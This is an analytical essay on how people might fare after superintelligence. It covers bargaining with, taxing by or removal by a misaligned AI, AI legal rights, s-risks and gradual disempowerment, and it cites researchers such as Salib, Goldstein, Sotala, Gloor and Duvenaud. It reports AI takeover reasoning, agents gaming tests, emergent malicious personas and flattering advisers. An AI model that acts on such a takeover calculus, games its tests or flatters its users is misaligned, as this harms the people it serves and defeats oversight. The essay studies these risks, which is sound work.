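In Thompson's model, the AI can take what people make but can't replace them. A real superintelligence might remove people and take their farmland, water and electricity for itself.

If the AI earns *R* per period from doing this, clearing people away is worth *S* + δ*R*/(1 − δ), and taxing them is better only if δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40 as before, an *R* of 20 raises the patience required to 0.75, and an *R* of 30 raises it to 0.86. Once *R* reaches 40, no AI is patient enough. If *R* is 50, an AI with a δ of 0.9 values taxing people at 400 and clearing them away at 550.

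Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it makes the AI more likely to get rid of them. If getting rid of people required a war with heavy losses, an impatient AI might not fight it. A patient AI would eventually make up the losses, because it would earn *R* instead of *T* in every later period.

A rough calculation suggests that people might find it hard to stay worth more to an AI than the land that feeds them. Farming takes up about a third of Earth's land, or some 6,000 square metres per person. Solar farms yield very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels on one person's share would supply about 60 kilowatts, enough to run a few dozen of today's AI chips around the clock. The true *R* may be much lower, because much of that land is poor pasture, the panels and chips would take resources to build, and people could eat from far less land.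 Even so, Thompson's argument holds only if the AI would get more from taxing a person than from using that person's land.

The balance would probably change over time. An AI that had just seized power might need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, so *T* would be far above *R*. Once robots could do that work, *T* would fall and *R* would rise. An AI whose goals never changed might therefore treat people well for years and then get rid of them.

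Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says such an AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit pollution and other damage. But he doesn't say what they could offer it.

### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living

Thompson thinks human output would stay valuable because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her.

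Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, then imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its servers, but it can't search for primes with the chips it uses to steer repair robots. It might therefore offer people something, perhaps a vaccine formula, in exchange for doing the repairs. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than repairs.

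This works only if the AI is short of something people don't use up. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do the repairs itself and let people "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. They suggest a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for example with fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. But making and running more chips also takes energy, so an AI that kept expanding could run short of energy again.

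A trade can benefit both sides and still pay the worker too little to live on. An AI wouldn't pay a person more for a job than it would cost the AI to do it. Suppose an AI would need ten hours of chip time, worth $50 an hour, to do repairs that take a person a day. The person could then earn up to $500 a day. If better software cut the chip time to three minutes, the most the person could earn would fall to $2.50. The AI would still gain by hiring someone for $2, but if AIs had bid up the price of land until a day's food cost $6, that person would go hungry.

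Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy in such an economy, because chip time might become extremely valuable. Comparative advantage alone doesn't show whether that would outweigh the fall in the chip time each job takes. Answering that requires models of wages under automation.

### The terms of a settlement

An AI might lose a lot by trying to get rid of people, even if their work was worthless. Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this would probably lead it to negotiate. War destroys resources and either side might lose, so two rational and well-informed parties should both prefer some settlement. He says they needn't share any values, since standard economic models of war assume that each side cares only about itself and still don't predict constant war. He also finds that most people expect genetically enhanced humans to trade with everyone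 else, however powerful they become. He accepts that negotiation could fail, and puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the economy this century.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the same idea with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

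People do well in this example because the two sides are equally strong. If the AI would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *c* of all resources, a settlement would leave people with between (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) and 1 − *p*(1 − *c*) of the resources. In the example, that is between 40% and 60%. If the AI were 99% likely to win a war that destroyed 1% of resources, people would get between 1% and 2%.

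Critics can therefore accept that an AI would negotiate and still expect it to offer terrible terms. *Agenda*, a research plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that has a 99.9% chance of defeating people in a conflict and offers them 0.1% of the reachable universe. According to the plan, this deal would be far better for people than a nearly hopeless fight, but needing it would be a sign that they had already failed catastrophically at alignment.

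By an estimate Nesov cites, 0.1% of the reachable universe is about four million galaxies, which ought to be plenty. But 0.1% of what is on Earth today would not be enough to live on. Even at Bangladesh's population density, housing everyone would take about 4% of the planet's land. An AI trying to expand quickly would also value resources most at the start, when each factory could build more factories. A settlement that promised people's descendants enormous wealth could still leave most people alive today without enough food.

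The two sides might also fail to agree, or one might break the agreement. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same kind of bargaining model to AI with broadly human abilities, and concludes that two common causes of war, poor information and the inability to make binding promises, are especially likely between people and AI. Information is poor because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Suppose people believed they had an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of resources, while the AI was 99% sure it would win. People would demand nearly half of everything, and the AI would offer at most 2%. If they did reach a deal, an AI that grew stronger every year could break it more easily each year.

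Barnett replies that people are often irrational too, yet most of them are at peace at any given time. This is a fair answer to the concern about misjudgements but a weaker one to the concern about broken promises, because people seldom become overwhelmingly stronger than their neighbours within a few years.

People might get better terms from an AI by making victory worth less to it. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. The damage would have to be large enough to matter to an AI that could rebuild, and if the system were triggered by accident, it could destroy what people live on.

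### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein mainly propose making peace more profitable before an AI becomes that strong. The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. A misaligned AI can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it, so it has little to lose by attacking. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib argues that this would push an AI that wanted power to seize it rather than negotiate.

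They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and keep the computing time. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can go on trading unless one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

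This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but for a very impatient AI no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ now measures patience from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that made a thousand trades a year could discount gains a year away by up to 45% and still prefer peace, but one that traded once a month could discount them by less than 1%. Even a patient AI would attack if it expected people to attack first.

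Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these studies could replace the other with machines. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would stop protecting people once they had nothing left to sell, and that rights wouldn't restrain an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses. In that case, they say, people would die with or without those rights.

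If the proposal worked, ordinary people might survive and prosper but lose influence, because AI systems could lawfully come to own most of the economy. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities fully private. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights. People without jobs might hope to live on taxes paid by AI systems, but very heavy taxes would take away the gains from trade that are supposed to keep the peace.

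### What markets can do about misaligned AI

Markets might also restrain AI systems that still work for companies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that split their computing power between useful work and something their owners don't want, such as gaming a test. Each agent's goal combines its firm's profits with the test score.

When AI agents across the software industry divert computing power from useful work, firms produce less and want fewer engineers, so engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make further useful work by the AI more profitable, so an agent that cares about profits diverts less than it otherwise would. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of keeping the AI in check.

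Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that this restraint weakens if diversion also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely. A disaster would destroy profits but leave the test scores intact, so agents that expect one have less reason to do useful work. They divert more, which makes a disaster even more likely. In one example, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, agents can end up diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of their computing power. By the paper's formula, the chance of disaster is roughly 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest.

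These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios could imply much greater losses. This is weak evidence because the answers were guesses about a hypothetical economy.

In the simplest version of the model, firms install too much AI, partly because they ignore the risk it creates for everyone else. People would be better off if all firms cut back slightly. But in an example with two industries, one industry installs too little. More AI there would make the other industry's product scarcer and more valuable, which would draw that other industry's agents back to useful work.

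Pinter also considers AI taking over more tasks while computing power stays fixed. In one example, the labour share falls from 65% to 55%. Output rises by about 5%, the share of computing power that AI agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%, and the risk of disaster falls from 5.5% to 3.2%. But wages fall by 11%, which makes people who live on their wages poorer.

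## The view that some outcomes would be worse than extinction

Whether survival would be good depends on what people's lives would be like. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a civilisation could survive in conditions so bad that extinction would have been better. They think preventing such futures is about as important as preventing extinction.

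They start from a chart by Nick Bostrom that sorts misfortunes by how many people they affect and how severe they are. Bostrom had included a level of severity called "hellish" but gave no concrete outcomes for it. Sotala and Gloor supply some:

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Everyone | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | A global "hellscape" |

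Sotala and Gloor cite a 2016 survey of seriously ill hospital patients as evidence that people consider some states worse than death. A majority said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. But these patients were predicting how they would feel, and people often adapt better than they expect. Sotala and Gloor also mention that slum dwellers in Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might guess, although satisfaction isn't the same as freedom from pain. Voluntary euthanasia is stronger evidence, because people who choose it know what their condition is like. But they are able to end their lives, and someone kept alive by an AI or a dictator might not be.

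Sotala and Gloor compare whole futures with a deliberately simple calculation. They count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. By this measure, a future is worse than extinction if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones.

Many s-risks would not meet that test. Suppose a trillion trillion people lived in the future and one in a million was in torment. That would be 10¹⁸ people, millions of times as many as have lived so far, but happy lives would still vastly outnumber theirs. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept this future, but people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject it.

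### Minds used as instruments

Factory farming is the usual precedent for suffering as a side effect. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Farmers crowd animals together because it makes meat cheap, not because they want to hurt them. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) argues that people tend to choose the most efficient solution to a problem whether or not it involves suffering, so better technology won't necessarily reduce suffering.

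Living people would suffer in this way only if a superintelligence got something from them that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Nesov replies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people.

He is probably right about labour, since an AI that can build a robot for any job gains nothing by keeping miners in misery. But his reply doesn't cover the years before such robots exist. Thompson's argument that a patient owner would look after its slaves offers some reassurance about those years, but only for workers who would be hard to replace.

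An AI might also have a use for other minds, which Nesov's reply doesn't rule out. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence could therefore give something like pain to the robots and programs that work for it. It might also simulate people to study their psychology, in enough detail that the simulated people were conscious. Some of these simulated people could be copies of people alive today, but most of the victims would be new digital minds.

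This could happen on a vast scale only if computer programs can suffer, programs that suffer are cheaper or quicker to make than equally useful ones that don't, and whoever is in charge doesn't care enough to accept the extra expense or delay. Nobody knows whether programs can suffer. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that don't suffer.

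Indifference could also lead to an outcome worse than extinction. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that even an AI successfully aligned with people's current values could make their moral blind spots permanent. Such an AI could treat digital minds as people now treat chickens and still be working as intended.

### Threats between powerful agents

Nesov's reply concerns suffering as a side effect, so it doesn't apply when someone uses suffering as a weapon or wants it for its own sake. Baumann makes the same point about the broader hope that technology will make suffering unnecessary.

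Suppose one AI wants factories that belong to a second AI, which cares about people. The first could threaten to torture people, or to create digital minds and torture them, unless it gets the factories. If the second AI gives in, nobody suffers. But it might refuse in order to discourage further threats, and the first might then carry out its threat so that others will believe its next one. The victims could be living people, later generations or digital minds, depending on whom the second AI cares about.

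This could happen only if at least two agents had enough power to hurt or resist each other, at least one of them cared about suffering, and they failed to reach a deal. It couldn't happen if a single AI quickly took control of everything, as Soares expects, unless that AI later met a rival from elsewhere.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even capable AIs might fail in this way and end up in conflicts that leave all of them worse off. They add that a conflict might be terrible for people but not for the AIs, which would then have less reason to avoid it.

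An AI that cares about people could put them in danger. Other superintelligences could create suffering to make it do what they wanted, much as kidnappers can exploit wealthy parents' love for their children. Sotala and Gloor therefore advise caution about giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal fails.

### A goal that is almost right

If an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, that goal doesn't depend on whether people are happy or miserable. If developers tried to teach an AI to care about people and it learned a slightly wrong goal, it could do much more harm. Researchers who study s-risks call this a near miss.

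Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, gives an extreme example in which an AI learns exactly what people value, but an error reverses its goal, so it creates as little of that as possible. According to DiGiovanni, OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem, when a bug trained a language model to write text that people rated poorly instead of avoiding it.

In a second example, which Tomasik considers slightly more realistic, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, and the creatures it makes suffer from depression or anxiety. An AI could also misjudge which human values matter most. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like propriety might allow a lot of avoidable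 pain.

The AI's goal would be about people, so its victims could include living people, though it might create far more minds later. This would happen only if developers came close to giving the AI human values, made a mistake that affected whether minds suffer, and couldn't correct it. A slightly mistaken idea of happiness would be harder to spot than a completely reversed goal, which developers would probably notice during testing.

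Research on aligning AI with human values could therefore increase the risk of near misses before reducing it. Tomasik illustrates the danger with a rough calculation. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Making an AI care about suffering could prevent at most that millionth. If there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this concern would be reversed, so that the AI created as much suffering as possible, trying to make the AI care would do more harm than good on average.

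Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He is also unsure whether near misses would cause more suffering than a completely misaligned AI, which would have no objection to simulating people in agony if that helped it pursue its goals.

An AI might also learn to be malicious during training. A language model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to act maliciously in other situations too, which is known as emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which took part in the original research, thinks malicious personas are an especially worrying alignment failure in terms of s-risks. It is also studying whether AI becomes spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

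This is the most direct experimental evidence for any of the mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. A model that acts like a villain may not have a lasting goal of hurting people. The center also helped develop a simple prompting technique that can prevent the effect.

### A cruel ruler with obedient AI

AI could also cause terrible suffering by doing exactly what a cruel person wanted. If such a person gained control of AI powerful enough to defeat all opposition, the victims would include living people, starting with the ruler's enemies, and perhaps the victims' descendants. This could happen even if no digital minds could suffer and the AI's goals weren't faulty.

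Past tyrants needed obedient guards and torturers, and every tyrant eventually died. AI could replace the guards, and it might keep a ruler alive much longer or continue enforcing the ruler's orders after death. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which also published Baumann's FAQ, says that earlier totalitarian regimes were temporary and localised, but that a stable global dictatorship may become possible.

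DiGiovanni gives a reason to think cruel people might be more likely than others to gain such power. Sadism tends to go together with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), so people who enjoy causing pain may also be unusually good at manipulation and keen to gain power.

A ruler who isn't a sadist might still torture people, because many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. However, a vindictive ruler might torment a few thousand enemies and leave everyone else comfortable. Life would be worse than death for most people only if the ruler hated most of them or considered most of them guilty.

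Dividing power among many people would not necessarily prevent cruelty either. Sotala and Gloor think that if an AI gave everyone now alive a planet or galaxy to use as they liked, some people would almost certainly use theirs to inflict widespread suffering. The victims would mostly be minds created for the purpose.

Sotala and Gloor count an outcome as an s-risk only if its suffering would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far, including that of animals. Even a dictatorship that made all eight billion people miserable for a lifetime might not meet that definition, since people kill that many land animals for meat about every six weeks, at the 2020 rate. Such a dictatorship could still be worse than death for the people living under it.

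### Likelihood and priority

Researchers who work on s-risks and those who give them less weight largely agree that the worst outcomes are improbable. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, guesses in its profile *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni also says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, though neither source gives a number.

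One reason to expect more happiness than suffering is that very few people want suffering for its own sake, while many want to be happy. An advanced civilisation would also have the means to give everyone a good life. Sotala and Gloor discuss a further argument from Carl Shulman, who considers civilisations that use some of their resources to produce pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible. If both take about the same energy, even a slight preference for kindness would produce more pleasure than suffering overall, though there could still be an enormous amount of suffering.

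Some people compare worrying about s-risks to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an infinite reward for $100. If even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth $100, you should pay, which seems absurd. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the chance of an s-risk isn't that small, because one could happen in many independent ways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, people could still suffer under a dictator.

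How much this supports the essay's argument depends on how likely each possibility is. Ten independent possibilities with a one-in-a-million chance each give a combined chance of about one in 100,000. If each has a 1% chance, the combined chance is nearly 10%. The essay argues more convincingly that cruelty, indifference and war have already caused suffering on a huge scale, but that doesn't show how likely they are to do so after superintelligence.

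People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about priorities. Baumann explains this with two ratios proposed by David Althaus. One is how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The other is how much suffering they expect in the future for each unit of happiness. Someone whose ratios are 10 and 1/100 gets a product of 0.1. Because this is below 1, they expect the future to be good overall and have reason to focus on preventing extinction. Someone with the same second ratio but a first ratio of 1,000 gets a product of 10, and has more reason to focus on preventing suffering.

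The case for making s-risks a priority also relies on how many minds might exist in the future. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. The size of that future population doesn't make anyone alive today more likely to be a victim. People concerned mainly about themselves and their families have more reason to worry about cruel rulers and threats than about programs that suffer in distant galaxies.

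Measures against extinction can also affect s-risks. Sotala and Gloor expected research on aligning AI with human values to reduce both kinds of risk. DiGiovanni is less sure, because the research could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient AI, or produce an AI whose values are nearly right instead of completely wrong, which could lead to more suffering. Sotala and Gloor recommend that people with different values work together on measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

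In 2026, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", while loss of control and extreme concentration of power were among its "core problems". In its profile of s-risks, the organisation estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them, and says that with so little research it is hard to know how likely s-risks are.

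## The view that people lose influence gradually even if every AI obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no misaligned AI seized power and no cruel ruler commanded an obedient one. Companies, governments and individuals would gradually hand more work and decisions to AI systems because the systems handled them better. This could happen even if every system did just what its operator asked. In the end, people might be unable to steer the economy or the state, or even to feed themselves.

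### Why societies serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. One reason they do is that people deliberately push them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that societies need human work and thought, so a society that starves its people soon stops working. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need people.

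They give the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay because someone pays the customer to work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

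If AI replaced human work, societies would no longer need people in this way, and people's deliberate efforts to steer their societies would also have less effect. A boycott, for example, would hardly hurt a company that sells mainly to the operators of other machines.

AI could also make societies better at producing things that are already bad for people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, gave 80,000 Hours the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know this, but anyone who makes something more worthwhile loses viewers. If every maker had an obedient AI, clickbait would probably just become more effective.

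The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the whole argument depends on how well societies serve people today, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. Duvenaud himself thinks people have little control over their governments, even in the West. He thinks Western governments have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because the governments needed them. If he is right, voting protects people less than they think, and they would lose more when their work stopped mattering.

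### How companies would come to leave people out

A company whose managers checked every AI decision would be slower than a rival whose managers didn't, and might go out of business. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes an imagined board that overrules its AI, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Duvenaud thinks the pressure to defer to AI would exist even in a society where everyone loved people and wanted to keep them involved. Once machines were safer surgeons than humans, letting a human operate would seem as reckless as letting a child do it.

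An AI workforce is also much easier to expand than a human one. Training another human specialist takes years, but a hospital could copy an AI specialist for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions when they hire people, while few comparable rules apply to AI.

Expecting automation could bring it sooner, because people might stop learning a skill before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies will probably choose another career. If enough students do the same, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have more reason to buy the AI. Investors and universities would make similar choices.

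People might make fewer and fewer of the decisions yet still live well on income from shares or government payments.

### A culture that no longer needs healthy people

Kulveit and colleagues include beliefs, habits and values in "culture", as well as art and media. They treat all of these as competing to spread from person to person. Some, such as a recipe or a good way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread more like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses or forcing them to join in.

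Until now, a culture could become only so harmful, because it needed living people to pass it on and communities ruined by their own culture tended to lose out to their neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that has since died out. He describes them as believing in no violence and no sex.

AI systems could remove this limit, because they can create, choose and spread cultural material themselves. An ideology that was terrible for people could then outlast its human believers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early, fairly harmless example of machines helping to spread a cultural pattern. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave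 like Sydney.

AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media. AI systems could test huge numbers of messages, find the ones people are least able to resist, and move on before anyone learned to recognise them.

Some people already campaign on behalf of particular AI models. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users who had become attached to it protested that the company gave in. Duvenaud accepts that these users weren't disempowered, since they got what they wanted. But he expects people to argue increasingly for giving AI systems resources and rights, perhaps at other people's expense.

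Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, accepts part of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that cultures have had to keep people productive and would no longer need to once AI did the work. But he thinks people would still shape culture as its customers if they kept their money. People would see that those exploited by AI were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing.

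Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want. People with almost no money who run anonymous political accounts can already influence the opinions of billionaires. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But people already own the companies that make clickbait, so ownership would help only if the owners cared about more than profit.

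One reader offered a more hopeful argument. Even if groups that favour human interests paid for only 1% of the AI systems that make content, their content might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could still choose it. So the outcome may depend on whether spending a hundred times as much on content makes it much more persuasive, and nobody knows whether it does.

### How losing influence in one place weakens it elsewhere

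Governments may not reliably restrain companies, and public opinion may not reliably restrain governments, because anyone with influence over business, politics or culture can use it to influence the others, for good or ill. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the more they succeeded, the more money they would have to spend on gaining influence.

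Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what voters see and hear. If voters instead get more direct control over the government, manipulative content can do more damage, because it only has to persuade the voters.

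Davidson reasonably asks why economies, cultures and states wouldn't keep each other good, given that they start out fairly good. Well-informed voters can make good laws, which can keep companies honest, so the connections between these systems could protect people. The argument that people gradually lose influence therefore needs a force that consistently works against them, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition would be that force.

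It isn't clear how strong that push would be. Duvenaud describes two conflicting models from a 2025 workshop he helped organise. In one, competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. In the other, two rival powers can reach a stable situation where both still spend a lot on it.

### From comfort to hardship

At first, people would probably lose power only in relative terms. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell to 5%, they would have five times as much as before, but the other 95% would go to things they hadn't chosen. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and bigger audiences than ever, and tribes have closer ties with each other, yet their cultures are marginal in the states they live in.

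Duvenaud thinks this comfortable period might last a long time, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps growing. The danger comes when that economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or something else becomes scarce again.

Absolute disempowerment could then follow even if people were richer than they are today. Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on the land, energy and raw materials that go into its food and housing. If its income rises tenfold but companies running AI bid up the price of these resources a hundredfold, the family has to spend all its income on them. If the price then doubles, it can afford only half of what it needs. Other things might be almost free, including entertaining virtual worlds and drugs that make people feel wonderful.

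Some necessities might also become impossible to buy because nobody makes them. Factories that produce tractors or fertiliser need enough customers, and if people accounted for a tiny part of all spending, manufacturers might switch to supplying data centres. This seems less likely than people being outbid, because cheap AI labour should make it easier to produce goods in small quantities for anyone who can pay.

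Duvenaud imagines his own family living on an acre of land. Others might come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. He thinks this kind of argument is already familiar, since people defend property taxes on the grounds that they encourage older owners to leave houses too big for them.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Earth is tiny compared with the rest of space, so people would surely have reached an agreement to keep part of it. This resembles Christiano's argument that an AI could spare people by giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would make such an agreement, and compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government could easily protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a strong reason to cut them down.

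The argument that sparing people would take few resources works best if one AI or government controls everything. An acre may be a billionth of a billionth of what a whole civilisation owns, but it could double the property of a neighbouring company. Duvenaud thinks future societies will get better at making binding agreements, but he worries that people will have lost their influence by then.

### Duvenaud's estimate

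In August 2025, Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed. That could include a future in which people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

This estimate covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, although Wiblin had asked him to separate them. He thinks the most likely future is a mixture in which people gradually lose influence until a coup or a misaligned AI takes what is left.

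Duvenaud's main reason is competition. He says every kind of animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out, and he expects the same for humanity unless it does something no species has managed before. But other animals couldn't see what was coming or make agreements about it. Duvenaud accepts that AI will help people do both, and says it isn't at all clear whether foresight and agreements will prove stronger than competition.

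His 70–80% estimate also depends on his values. It would be only 5–10% if he thought a future of thriving, competing beings was good even without people. Someone could therefore agree with most of his predictions, including the risk that people are replaced, and still reject his estimate.

In a 2024 statement that the paper quotes, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, on top of the risk from other causes. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. He thought the likely causes would be pollution, exhausted resources and war, as automated industries stopped needing people and used up or poisoned what people need to survive.

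### Whether good advice would save those in charge

Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power in this way if AI was aligned. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, the people who own AI would receive the income from it and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it.

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how those at the top would lose control. He pictures a few dominant countries and AI companies, with perhaps dozens of people in charge. Each could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where events were heading, learn that they were about to lose power, and agree with the others to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands.

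He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI make decisions, since people are often selfish and incompetent. And because the problem would develop slowly, people could study it as it emerged and use AI to help solve it.

Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doesn't think it would necessarily be enough. Leaders can see a war coming and still fail to stop it, because each side's precautions alarm the other. Owners can also miss out on new wealth even when they see it being created. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. By his account, they still ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

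Living on investments is also less secure than having a job. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have no way to replace them if they are lost. And their claim to those investments depends on the state being willing to enforce it.

Kulveit replies that it matters whom the AI would obey. If a government's AI systems served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and citizens and other parts of the state would resist. He points out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, although the king has very little say in how the government spends it.

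Davidson wasn't convinced, and asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. A reader added that British kings didn't lose their power without noticing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and its allies overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This makes the monarchy a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a slow, peaceful loss of control.

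Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept the loss, happy to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI do as it pleased afterwards. Davidson replied that they could hand over to an AI that represented their interests instead. The author was more worried that such an AI might be less capable, so anyone who insisted on using it would fall behind. This is plausible, but it partly concedes Davidson's point, because the AI systems that ended up in charge would then be misaligned.

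### Whether people would want the truth

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. In one version, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell AI that flatters its users, because people prefer it. Governments choose AI that justifies what they already want to do. Eventually hardly anyone has an adviser that would warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it fairly unlikely. He argued that AI has to be truthful about things people can check, which might make it truthful about other things, and that companies could keep honest models for their own use.

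There is some evidence that users like advice that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, or that the user was leaving moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

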